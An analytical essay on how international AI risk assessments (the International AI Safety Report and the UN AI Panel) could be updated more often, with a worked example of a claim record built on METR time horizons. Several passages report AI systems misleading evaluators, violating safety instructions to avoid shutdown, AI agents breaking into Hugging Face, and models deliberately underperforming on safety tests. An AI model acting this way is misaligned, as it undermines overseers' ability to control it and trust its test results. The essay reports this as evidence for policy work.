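# Proposals for rolling, modular or continuous AI risk assessment

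## The two international AI assessments and the ways a report can be updated

A scientific assessment is a group of experts' judgement of what existing research shows, written for decision-makers. The best-known examples are the climate reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Artificial intelligence has two international efforts of this kind. The International AI Safety Report (the Report), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, came out in full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) is a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly created in August 2025. Both work mainly towards one large document a year, but the evidence about AI changes within months, so people have proposed various ways to update an assessment more often without losing what makes it useful.

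### What an assessment adds

A minister who wants to know whether AI is making cyberattacks worse could read a literature review. Its author will have chosen the question and summarised the field for other researchers, and one journal's referees may be the only people who checked the result. She could also read an AI company's report on its own model, which often contains evidence nobody else could gather, since the company can test the model before release and watch how customers use it. But the company chooses the tests and has a product to sell. Developers also have incentives to keep important information to themselves, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the second edition of the Report.

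An assessment involves no new experiments. Its writers judge how strong the evidence is in reviews, company documents and other sources of decent quality. Under the rules for the Report, which the UK government published as the *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), writers are asked to state where experts agree, explain where and why they disagree, and make no policy recommendations. In the 2026 summary's discussion of cyberattacks, for example, Bengio and his co-authors cite a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Drawing partly on AI companies' own security analyses, they report that criminals and state-associated groups are using general-purpose AI in their operations. They add that it remains uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more. That is the question a minister most needs answered, and no company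 could credibly settle it for its own products.

In September 2026, Bengio similarly distinguished what scientists know about AI risks from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate", where experts still disagree, according to the AFP story in The Straits Times, *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* (2026). Making this distinction publicly is a large part of an assessor's job.

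International AI assessments also have a political side, which literature reviews lack. Tony Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. In June 2026, he argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments need assessments attuned to political realities, and that scientists need freedom from political influence to be believed. The two international bodies balance these needs differently, which shows in who controls the text.

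### How the Report comes about

The UK commissioned Bengio to lead the Report and announced it at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. An interim version followed in May 2024 (UK government, *International AI Safety Report*, 2024), and the first full edition in January 2025. The second edition came out on 3 February 2026, according to the press release of the International AI Safety Report (2026).

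More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition, led by Bengio as Chair, with two lead writers and three chapter leads under him. Staff from the UK AI Security Institute and from Mila, the Montreal institute he founded, ran the secretariat. Outside specialists first reviewed early drafts. The writers then merged the chapters into one draft and sent it to senior researchers acting as advisers, representatives of companies and civil society organisations, and an Expert Advisory Panel. This panel, which is separate from the UN's Panel, consists of nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, including China, India, Saudi Arabia, the UK, France, the EU, the OECD and the UN. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, whose models the report covers, were among the companies that sent comments.

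Reviewers advise, and the writers take up their comments "where appropriate". Under the 2024 rules, the Chair and the secretariat must try to reach consensus among the state nominees, but if they fail, the Chair has the final say on the scope, the membership of the writing group and the wording. Nominees who still disagree may have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. The UK wrote those rules for the first two versions only and asked for a review before later ones, but the 2026 edition describes much the same arrangement. The independent writers had full discretion over the content, the advisory panel gave only technical feedback, and the Chair had ultimate responsibility. Governments therefore choose advisers but do not approve the text. This differs from the IPCC, where governments approve the summaries for policymakers, although the UK government modelled its principles partly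 on the practice of such bodies.

A Chair with the final say could in principle approve a changed paragraph in an afternoon. Updates take months because of the time needed to draft a long text and circulate it among dozens of reviewers.

Each edition also needs an evidence cutoff, a date after which the writers stop considering new research. The 2026 edition used evidence "published before December 2025" and came out about two months after the cutoff. That is quick for a document of this size, but anyone who consults it in October 2026 is still relying on evidence at least ten months old. In 2025 the writers tried to fill a similar gap with two shorter "key updates", the second of which appeared on 25 November, according to the Australian government's *Second key update* (2025).

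Bengio and his colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They dropped topics the 2025 edition had included, such as bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts. They said they did this partly so that the Report would complement the UN Panel's broader work.

### The Panel and what it may publish

In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, UN member states agreed to set up a scientific panel on AI. Costa Rica and Spain, which facilitated the talks on its terms, released the first full text, or "zero draft", on 19 March 2025, according to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*. The calendar in the UN's *AI Panel and Dialogue* shows that delegations had reached a fifth reading by 12 May. The Assembly adopted the final version as resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025.

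The UN General Assembly's resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), provides for 40 members who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The Secretary-General recommends the candidates and the Assembly appoints them. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ* states that more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied and that the Assembly made its appointments in February 2026. The Inquirer reported that the United States objected to the selection as "nontransparent". UN staff support the work but do not review or approve the findings. The 40 members have to agree on the text among themselves, and no member has the final word that the Chair has over the Report. The members elected two co-chairs, Bengio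 and the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa, so Bengio has a leading role in both assessments.

The General Assembly's resolution requires the Panel to issue its assessments as "one annual policy-relevant but non‑prescriptive summary report", which it describes as "including" whatever thematic briefs the Panel finds necessary. The Panel presents this report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting of governments and other interested parties. Its co-chairs may also update the General Assembly up to twice a year. These updates are about the Panel's work and are not interim assessments. Their stated purpose is to hear member states' views in a live exchange. The Panel's mandate excludes military uses of AI.

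Read literally, the clause could make thematic briefs part of the annual report. The Panel reads it more broadly and treats the briefs as separate documents that it can issue at any time. This matters because the briefs are the only written output for which the resolution sets no date.

The zero draft, which the International Chamber of Commerce reproduced paragraph by paragraph with comments (ICC, 2025), was looser. Under it, the Panel was to provide assessments "through timely and adaptive outputs that address rapid advancements in the field". A later paragraph called for "timely and responsive outputs, including one annual report synthesizing key AI research trends". The word "including" allowed for outputs other than the annual report, and working groups were also to prepare "assessments and technical briefs". Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific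 Panel on AI*, thought the language on timeliness set the Panel well apart from most independent scientific panels, which work in fields "where science moves slowly".

The final text contains none of those phrases. The Panel's assessments now consist of the annual report, and briefs are the only flexible element. The draft had proposed a 20-member expert committee, appointed by the Secretary-General, to oversee all outputs, and a 40-member advisory committee elected by the Assembly. Member states merged the two into a single body of 40. These changes don't show that they rejected frequent assessment, since they also gave the Panel complete discretion over the number and subjects of its briefs. But if the Panel wanted to publish a revised chapter every quarter, for example, it would now probably have to call each one a brief.

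The panel had little time for such questions in its first year. Its members first met on 3 March 2026, online, and Secretary-General António Guterres told them they were in "a race against time", according to the UN's *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*. They met in person in Madrid in April. The co-chairs gave the General Assembly their first update on 19 June. The panel released a report on 1 July, 120 days after its first meeting and in time for the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Bengio told the Assembly that the document could not be comprehensive under such a deadline, according to the automatic transcript in UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). The members therefore called it preliminary.

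They divided the subject into seven areas, each with its own working group:

- the science of AI, its advances and where it is heading
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* schedules the next annual report for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, ten months after the preliminary one. In its press release of 1 July, the Panel (2026) called itself "designed to move with the technology" and promised regular assessments and thematic briefs, but gave no dates for them.

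### Five formats and one finding

People who want assessments to keep up with AI use words like "living", "rolling" and "continuous" loosely. This section distinguishes five formats and uses one finding to show how they differ. The 2026 edition says it is uncertain whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. The example supposes that a careful study in June 2026 then shows that attackers gain much more.

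A periodic report is a single document that covers the whole subject, comes out at fixed intervals and stays unchanged in between. Its writers would take up the June study only when they prepare the next edition, together with everything else that appeared before the cutoff. If they kept to last year's calendar, they would publish in February 2027, eight months after the study. In return, every part of the report rests on evidence up to the same date, so the chapters on cyberattacks and safeguards should not contradict each other.

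In a rolling update, the authors revise the existing text in steps, and they date and keep each version. In July, for example, they might replace only the sentence about attackers and defenders, number the new text 1.1, and leave 1.0 online for officials who have already cited it.

A modular assessment consists of parts, usually chapters, that their authors can revise and publish separately. The cyberattack chapter, for example, would have its own team, review and publication date. That team might reissue the whole chapter in September, revised throughout to reflect the June study, while the jobs team leaves its chapter unchanged until the new year. This takes more work than changing a sentence, and it leaves readers with chapters of different ages.

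Continuous assessment has no editions. The assessors gather and judge evidence as it arrives, so within days or weeks of the June study's publication they would have read it, rated it and, if they found it sound, changed their judgement on attackers and defenders. Someone who asked on 1 August what the assessors thought would get their judgement as of that day, but to cite it she would need a snapshot, a dated, fixed copy of the text. A rolling report also changes often, but it is published in versions, and its authors stand by each version until the next.

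A trigger-based briefing is a short assessment that a body issues because a stated event has occurred. The June study might not trigger one, for example if the stated event were a break-in at a real organisation by an AI agent that no human was directing. When such a break-in happened, the body's experts would write and publish a few pages about it and leave the main report unchanged. The nearest case so far is the Panel's first thematic brief, on the breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by agents under evaluation at OpenAI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the brief on 21 September. However, the Panel chose the event itself, because the General Assembly had not stated one in advance.

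These formats settle different questions, although they are often discussed as if they were points on one scale from slow to fast. The rolling and modular formats leave some questions open.

| Format | When do the authors revise? | How much do they revise? | What prompts them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic | At fixed intervals | The whole document | The calendar |
| Rolling | Open | The passages that need it | Open |
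| Modular | Open | One part at a time | Open |
| Continuous | At any time | Any claim the evidence affects | New evidence |
| Trigger-based | Soon after the event | Nothing; they add a short text | A stated event |

Formats can be combined where one leaves something unspecified that another sets. A body could divide its report into modules, revise the cyberattack module every six months and the others once a year, and bring a revision forward after a serious incident. It could also keep a rolling text all year and freeze a snapshot each spring for ministers to discuss. Strictly, a report that changes between editions is no longer periodic, but the ministers would still receive one document on a known date. Only the periodic and continuous formats exclude each other outright, because they set opposite schedules. An objection to one format may therefore not apply to the others. For example,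 the claim that 40 experts cannot agree on a text every week counts against continuous assessment by consensus, but perhaps not against an annual report with two modules that are updated more often.

Both bodies already mix formats modestly. The Report is periodic and has had key updates between editions, and the Panel has briefs alongside its annual report. As of early October 2026, neither appears to have announced a new schedule. If the third Report follows the pattern of the first two, it would come out in early 2027, though that extrapolates from only two dates. The Panel's May 2027 date stands. The Assembly may then reconsider the Panel's terms during its 82nd session, when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, and member states that want a different schedule could write one into the mandate at that point.

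## The case for updating more often, and its weak points

The people who write the Report have themselves said that one edition a year is too few. On the day they released the first key update, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, wrote that no single annual report could capture the pace of change. This is a good reason to publish more often only if four things are true:

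1. The evidence about AI changes materially between one edition and the next.
2. The changes matter to decisions that people take before the next edition.
3. Shorter or more frequent documents would reach those people in time.
4. Such documents would keep the qualities that make the annual report trusted.

If any of these is false, the argument fails. It may hold for some topics and not others, since evidence about cyberattacks can change in a month while evidence about jobs barely changes.

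### How much changes in a year

Bengio and his co-writers illustrated the pace with the length of software tasks that the best AI systems complete half the time, which they wrote had grown from about 40 minutes in January 2025 to over two hours in August. The figure comes from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. Its researchers estimate how long each task would take a skilled person, then test AI systems to find the task length at which they succeed half the time. "Two hours" therefore means two hours of a person's work, however long the machine takes. The key update itself, *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), gave a rise from 18 minutes to over two hours "over the past year". The two accounts are compatible because they start from different months.

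The time horizon in METR's chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, had reached at least 16 hours by May 2026. An official still relying on the October figure of about two hours would have underestimated it by a factor of about eight. The comparison is rough, since METR considers readings above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks and has recalculated some older values, but only a very large correction would erase the difference.

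In October the three writers concluded that AI capabilities were advancing quickly and steadily. In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that improvement had not slowed and was potentially accelerating, and cited a study in which the length of certain software tasks doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, two hours in August 2025 becomes roughly five to ten hours by May 2026, so an official who remembered only the trend would have had a much more accurate picture than one who remembered only the number. Authors can prevent much of this ageing without publishing more often by printing a rate of change beside each figure. But the rate can also change. The Panel's chart shows the doubling time falling from 6.6 months to 4.6 after October 2024.

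Some decisions depend on the figure itself. Suppose a ministry lets its staff use AI agents on condition that a person checks the result of each task. Each check covers about two hours' worth of human work at the 2025 figure, but two full working days' worth at the 2026 figure, and the agent still fails half the time on tasks of that length. The ministry might reasonably want a different rule. A change in a figure is material when it crosses a threshold that affects someone's decision. If the figure has only moved further in the expected direction, readers can usually manage without an update.

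Many figures go out of date without changing the conclusions they support. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues wrote that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week. Five months later, the Panel counted over a billion weekly users of conversational AI. Both used the figure to show that people have taken up AI very quickly and very unevenly across countries. Cyberattacks are a more surprising case. In October 2025, Bengio and colleagues reported that the share of real software vulnerabilities for which leading models could write a working exploit in one attempt had risen from below 10% to almost 30% within the year. They still considered the balance between attackers and defenders unclear, both then and in the next full edition.

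Test scores have changed even faster. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the best score was about 25% in the October article and 88% in the Panel's report. But the two documents give different scores for the beginning of 2025, about 10% in the article and 19% in the report. Publishing more often would not remove such discrepancies and might well produce more of them.

An outdated conclusion is more dangerous than an outdated figure, because readers cannot correct it by extrapolating. When the first edition appeared in January 2025, reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, were new and their implications uncertain. By October, the developers of all major general-purpose models were improving reasoning with reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards correct answers. The resulting gains came largely without larger training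 runs. A government that planned to identify risky models by the size of their training runs would have needed to know this before writing the rule.

Views on loss of control shifted even more abruptly. In the October update, Bengio and colleagues noted that evidence of AI systems misleading their evaluators came mainly from laboratories, and that its meaning for real use was very uncertain. On 1 July 2026 the Panel's example of systems violating safety instructions to avoid shutdown still came from the laboratory, although the Panel added that cases of AI agents breaking instructions were accumulating. Later that month AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system if it had the wrong goal, enough ability to pursue it and surroundings that allowed it to. According to the Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way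 AI models are currently trained*, Bengio said in September that all three had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory", which readers could not have learned from any trend line in the July report.

Updating a text more often does not add the subjects it leaves out. The scope of the 2026 edition was deliberately narrowed, so updated versions of its chapters would still omit copyright, for example. The Panel covers a wider field, but it listed seven areas in which it could not yet draw confident conclusions, including economy-wide productivity, the true extent of the risk from AI-assisted biological weapons, and whether the instruments governments use to regulate AI work. In some of these areas the studies are missing or thin, and publishing more often will not supply them. The Panel plans briefs on subjects including the environment, child safety and governance instruments, and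 possibly space, quantum technology, the courts and financial markets. Most of these would deepen or widen its coverage rather than update old findings.

Evidence about jobs has moved more slowly. In October 2025 Bengio and colleagues found that headline figures for jobs and wages had changed little despite wide use of AI. Nine months later the Panel cited an American study in which employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, along with Danish data showing effects near zero. It concluded that research does not yet allow a clear answer. A jobs chapter could probably go a year without an update and not mislead anyone, but a chapter on AI agents would need updating sooner.

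### Whether decisions depend on it

Both bodies describe an "evidence dilemma". Bengio and colleagues write in the 2026 edition that AI systems improve rapidly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is difficult to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, but one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The Panel, which cites the Report for the idea, puts more weight on the danger of waiting, because by the time the evidence exists, it may be too late to use it. UN News (2026) explained the problem by noting that the technology "may already have moved on".

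This is partly an argument for faster assessments, but the dilemma comes from two delays. Researchers need time to study a new system and its effects, and assessors then need time to judge and publish the findings. More frequent updating shortens only the second delay. The 2026 edition's cutoff was the start of December 2025, so if the next edition appears in February 2027, the newest evidence in the old one will be 14 months old. With quarterly updates and the same two months of preparation, it would never be more than about five months old. The nine-month difference matters a great deal for AI agents. It matters less for employment or productivity because, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in October, such effects take time to appear and researchers need time to collect and analyse the data.

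The Panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable", and its remedies address researchers' delay in producing evidence. It wants tests in which AI systems carry out tasks in changing environments, methods for examining what happens inside a model, and continuous measurement of systems after release. All of these would produce evidence sooner, while an assessment could only report that evidence, however often it was updated.

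Updates could help more with the danger of acting too early. A government that expects a new assessment in three months can adopt a provisional rule and plan to revisit it, so a mistake would do less harm. This seems a better argument for updating than the one about waiting, but it assumes that governments actually revisit their rules.

Governments may also be slow for reasons that have nothing to do with evidence. The October article gives no example of a government that decided wrongly because its information was old, and the decisions it does mention are those of companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all used their own test results when they released models with extra protections in 2025, because of the information the models could provide about biological and other weapons. At the launch of the Panel's report, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "the science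 is here" and "do not wait", according to UN News (2026). If he is right, a shortage of recent science is not holding governments back.

The Panel's other explanation is that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. It cites UN figures showing that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance, and that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. A ministry gains little from receiving a chapter on AI agents four times a year if no one there can interpret it.

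Guterres's claim that decisions depend on recent evidence is strongest where the evidence changes fastest. People who want to act against AI-generated images of child abuse don't need another quarter's data to know that the harm is real. But the question of whether companies can keep control of their agents looked different in September 2026 than it had on 1 July. A body that wants to update more often might therefore start with the risks where evidence changes fastest.

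### The same dispute over climate reports

Climate scientists debated more frequent updates in September 2017, when the IPCC was planning its sixth assessment, due in 2022. Katharine Hayhoe, an atmospheric scientist at Texas Tech University, called the seven-year process obsolete and a waste of experts' time, according to Inside Climate News' *Has the UN Climate Assessment Process Become Obsolete?*. She wanted the IPCC to update chapters or figures step by step. She said research on ice sheets, natural climate variations and the causes of extreme weather had "changed massively" since the cutoff for the previous assessment, and she found it inexcusable that decision-makers would have to wait until 2022 to see this in an IPCC report. Kevin Trenberth of the US National Center for Atmospheric Research also wanted continual updates, and had proposed in 2013 that the IPCC become a kind of climate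 service, providing a steady stream of information on how the climate is changing and why.

Andrew Weaver, who contributed to every assessment from 1995 until he left research for the legislature of British Columbia, thought the cycle was too slow for a different reason. He argued that the promise of a more certain and detailed report gives politicians a ready excuse to do nothing.

Hayhoe and Weaver were on the same side, but their reasons lead to different expectations for AI. If Hayhoe is right, decision-makers lack current science and would use it if they had it. If Weaver is right, some of them would rather not decide, and a faster cycle might not help. It could remove their excuse for waiting, because a new assessment would always be available, but it could also give them a new excuse every few months, because another would always be coming. Postponing a decision until next quarter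 sounds more reasonable than postponing it for five years, so Weaver's worry may apply even more to short cycles than to long ones. An assessing body could reduce the problem by stating in each update which conclusions it does not expect to change.

The comparison has limits, because the IPCC's interval between reports was seven times as long as the AI bodies' interval. Hayhoe's complaint would have been much weaker if climate reports had appeared every year. But if the task-length figure doubles every four to seven months, it grows three- to eightfold between annual editions, far faster than the best-known figures in climate science.

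### Reaching readers in time

The record so far is short. The first key update appeared nine months after the first edition. Its newest figure for task length, from August 2025, was about two months old on publication, and so was the newest evidence in the full 2026 edition. The update therefore helped mainly by adding another publication that year. The second update followed in November and the new edition in February, so readers got three documents in under four months after nine months with none. A regular schedule would have spaced them more usefully.

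The Panel's brief on the Hugging Face breach came out about two months after the event. That was early enough for diplomats, since the Panel presented it at the General Assembly in the week when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was due to brief the Security Council. It was far too late for the people who had to contain the breach, though they were unlikely to turn to a UN panel for help. Whether an assessment arrives in time therefore depends on which decision-makers it is meant for, and advocates of faster updating seldom specify this.

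Readers may also struggle to keep up with more documents. In 2015 the IPCC considered replacing its sixth assessment with a larger number of shorter special reports. Inside Climate News reported that many governments objected, particularly those of developing countries, which have less capacity to write comprehensive reports of their own. The IPCC's members eventually ordered both the full assessment and three special reports, so the shorter reports added to the reading load instead of replacing the assessment. A government with a team that follows AI can make good use of a stream of short papers, but one with a single official on the subject may prefer one document that covers everything.

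Translation also causes delays. The Panel's website has the executive summary of its July report in all six official UN languages, but the full text only in English and French. A brief that the Panel wrote quickly in English would have to be translated before it reached many of the ministries that most need it.

### Early findings and trust

Assessors who publish sooner must rely more on new studies, and later work may overturn some of them. The Panel describes a 2025 experiment that shows how this can happen. Nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye practised mathematics, some with an ordinary chatbot, some with a version that gave guided hints, and some without AI. In practice sessions, the ordinary chatbot group did 48% better than those without AI, and the group with hints did 127% better. When the researchers assessed the students later, those who had relied on the ordinary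 chatbot underperformed. The researchers waited for the later result, but an assessor who had seen only the practice scores would have reported that the ordinary chatbot was beneficial.

Caveats can help with this, and even a short document has room for them. In the October update, Bengio and colleagues wrote that the best models could solve over 60% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software engineering tasks. They also reported an analysis in which models' output overlapped word for word with the test problems by up to 35%, compared with 18% for similar tasks from other tests, a sign that the models had memorised some questions in training. On a test designed to avoid this, the top reasoning model solved 53% of the medium-difficulty tasks and none of the hard ones without external tools. Someone who read the whole passage would not have been badly misled, but someone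 who read only the summary at the front would have seen the 60% figure without these caveats.

Frequent updating probably introduces more mistakes but leaves each one uncorrected for less time. An error in an annual report can survive for a year, while one in a rolling text could be corrected within a week. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what readers do before the correction. A school can stop using a chatbot in an afternoon, but a parliament that has passed a law based on an early finding will take much longer to undo it.

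Faster assessment may also make assessors more dependent on AI companies, which can test their own models before anyone else. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, already see this weakness in the Panel's first report. They point out that the Panel warns about developers assessing their own systems but bases its claims about capabilities, including the doubling time for task length, largely on evidence from developers or sources close to them. They also criticize the Panel for smoothing over disagreements among its 40 members.

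According to The National (2026), Panel co-chair Maria Ressa said the Panel was deliberately cautious and included only findings with broad scientific consensus. This requirement protects the Panel's credibility, and Tony Oweke warned in his piece for the Council on Foreign Relations that bodies of this kind lose authority when they fail to balance scientific credibility and political legitimacy. The requirement also limits what an update could contain, because experts often disagree most about the newest findings. Bengio and his co-writers said their key updates kept the Report's high standards and expert input, but those were two short documents in one autumn. In 2017, Jonathan Lynn, the IPCC's head of communications, told Inside Climate News that it was unclear how the repeated rounds of drafting, comment and review could fit into continuous climate assessments.

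## A standing evidence base

Drafting and review are slow partly because the same people gather and weigh the research and write a text that dozens of reviewers can accept. A standing evidence base separates these jobs. A team maintains a public record of claims about AI, with the evidence for each, throughout the year. When a report is due, its writers work from that record instead of starting with a literature search. The evidence is assessed continuously, but the reports that ministers read can still come out on fixed dates.

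Neither the Report nor the Panel appears to have a public evidence base of this kind. Several other organisations maintain resources that would serve part of its purpose.

### How a claim record works

The editors begin by dividing a subject into claims narrow enough for a study to contradict. "AI makes cyberattacks worse" is too broad, because it combines claims about what models can do, what criminals do with them and whether defenders gain as much. The evidence on each of these is different, so each needs its own record, with seven parts:

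1. the claim and its scope
2. the studies that support it, with their dates and sources
3. the studies that contradict or limit it, also with dates and sources
4. a grade for how confident the assessors are
5. the name of the person who maintains the record, and when she will next check it
6. a log of every change
7. the reports that have used the record, and which version they used

The grades need written rules, or each maintainer will apply her own. For example, the editors might reserve "high" for claims that two independent groups support with different methods, use "medium" for one good study or several with the same weakness, and use "low" where the evidence is thin or conflicting. Independence is easy to misjudge. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, has a page called *METR Time Horizons* that takes its numbers directly from METR. A maintainer who listed both as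 support would count METR twice.

METR's time horizons are a good example of a record because METR has changed both its tests and its calculations since it first published them. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that growth might have sped up since 2024. Separate tests in the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also show improvement, with models completing hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, up from less than 5% in late 2023.

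Other evidence limits the claim. In January 2026 one of the paper's main authors warned on METR's website that many people overstate the precision of the measurements (METR 2026). The same author put growth over the previous nine months at about sixfold, a doubling every three and a half months rather than every seven. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that METR had only 14 samples between one and four hours, the range that the best models of 2025 had reached.

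A record built from these sources might look like this. The studies are real, but the grades and version dates are invented.

| Part | Version 1.0, 26 January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claim | The length of software task that the best AI systems complete half the time has doubled about every seven months since 2019. |
| Scope | Self-contained tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. "Length" is the time a skilled person needs. |
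| Evidence for | *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (March 2025). AI Security Institute (December 2025): a steep rise on separate tests, but no doubling time. |
| Evidence against | METR (22 January 2026): recent growth looks much faster than seven months. *How to game the METR plot*: very few tasks of one to four hours. |
| Confidence | High that the length is growing fast. Medium that seven months is the right rate since 2019. Low that growth has sped up. |
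| Maintainer | One named researcher and a deputy |
| Next check | When METR changes its tasks, or after six months |
| Change log | 1.0: first version |
| Used in | No report yet |

Three days later a new study arrives. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) recalculates the horizons with 228 tasks instead of 170, including 31 tasks of eight hours or more instead of 14. The maintainer first checks whether the study is independent evidence. It is a better version of the earlier estimate, not an independent one, since the same organisation ran the tests and kept most of its method. For Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest models at the time, the upper end of the uncertainty range fell from 4.4 times the best estimate to 2.3 times. The new doubling time was about 196 days over the period since 2019, but only 89 days since 2024.

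She then looks for weaknesses. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest, and it acknowledged that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks are in the set. She therefore enters the study in both evidence fields and changes five parts of the record.

| Part | Version 1.1, 9 February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claim | The length has doubled every six to seven months since 2019, and about every three months since 2024. |
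| Evidence for | Add METR (29 January 2026): a larger set of tasks, with tighter estimates. |
| Evidence against | Add METR (29 January 2026): few measured human times for the longest tasks; the trend depends on the mix of tasks. |
| Confidence | High that the length is growing fast. Medium that growth has sped up (was low). Low that three months is the right recent rate. |
| Change log | 1.1: new study; recent rate added to the claim; confidence in the speed-up raised. |

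The low grade for the recent rate would have proved sensible, since the Panel's July chart showed slower growth. A report quoting version 1.1 would have included the warning, and an official reading it in the autumn could have checked the record to see whether the claim still held.

It seems reasonable to let the maintainer add a study by herself, because leaving one out does more damage than including a weak one, but to require a second expert's approval before she changes the claim's wording or grade. Most updates would then take an afternoon, and only those that alter a conclusion would need more people.

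### What exists already

Six collections come closest to this design. None of them has all seven parts.

| Collection | Scope | Update rule | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Risks that published frameworks name | Quarterly goal for 2025 | Evidence about each risk |
| OECD incident monitor | Incidents and hazards in the news | Daily | Verification |
| Concordia AI's platform | Tests of models from 15 developers | Quarterly reports | Other groups' studies |
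| AI Security Institute's trends report | Its own tests of over 30 models | Editions, the first in December 2025 | Other groups' studies |
| METR's tracker | Time horizons of selected models | When a measurement is ready | Complete coverage |
| Epoch AI's time horizon page | METR's time horizons | Depends on METR | Independent measurements |

In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) describe MIT's "living database" of 1,725 risks from 74 taxonomies and frameworks. They built it because people who discuss AI risks often use one word for different problems, or different words for the same problem. A risk's inclusion is no evidence of how likely or serious it is, and the total can rise simply because more people write frameworks. The repository could help editors decide which claims need records, but it wouldn't help them much to fill in those records.

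The MIT AI Risk Repository's schedule also shows how hard regular updating is. *Repository Updates* (2024) announced plans for an update every quarter of 2025, but the repository's site lists updates for April and December of that year. The December update added nine frameworks and about 200 risk categories (*Repository Update*, 2025).

The incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, is much faster. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a commercial service processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. The OECD then uses language models to sort the events that involve AI, about 1,000 a day. A small model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one decides whether each remaining event is an "incident", in which AI led to actual harm, or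 a "hazard", in which it plausibly could have. The larger model then reads the individual articles, and if most of them point to a different label, the event's label changes.

The process runs every day on events that are one to four days old, and articles that appear later are likely to be recorded as separate events. The OECD does not independently verify the reports, and it acknowledges that they probably cover only some of the world's incidents. It gives two different figures for the number of incidents and hazards found each day, about 10 and about 30. An assessor could use the monitor to find cases worth investigating, but a rising count might mean more harm, more press coverage or a change in how the models sort articles.

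Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety, tests models itself. Its first report covered the third quarter of 2025 and four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. According to *10 key insights*, Concordia's summary, the highest risk index rose within a year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. Results differed widely between developers. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed at low risk throughout, while the loss-of-control index for xAI's Grok models rose sharply.

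Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, announced the report for the first quarter of 2026 on 29 May, two months after the quarter ended. Concordia launched a second version of the platform in July and announced in August that the risk indices had risen severalfold. A change log should show how much of the rise comes from the models and how much, if any, from the new version, so that readers can compare the new indices with those of 2025.

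The UK's AI Security Institute has unusually good access to advanced AI models and has evaluated over 30 of them since November 2023. Its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that until December 2025 it shared most results only within government and with AI companies. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) calls the report the Institute's first public overview of two years of testing. However, a model could deliberately underperform on such tests. *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British trade association techUK, notes that some models can do this when testers prompt them to, and that the Institute's detection methods may become less effective as models improve. The Institute had not caught any model doing so intentionally in its tests. These findings belong in the "evidence against" field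 of every record that depends on such tests.

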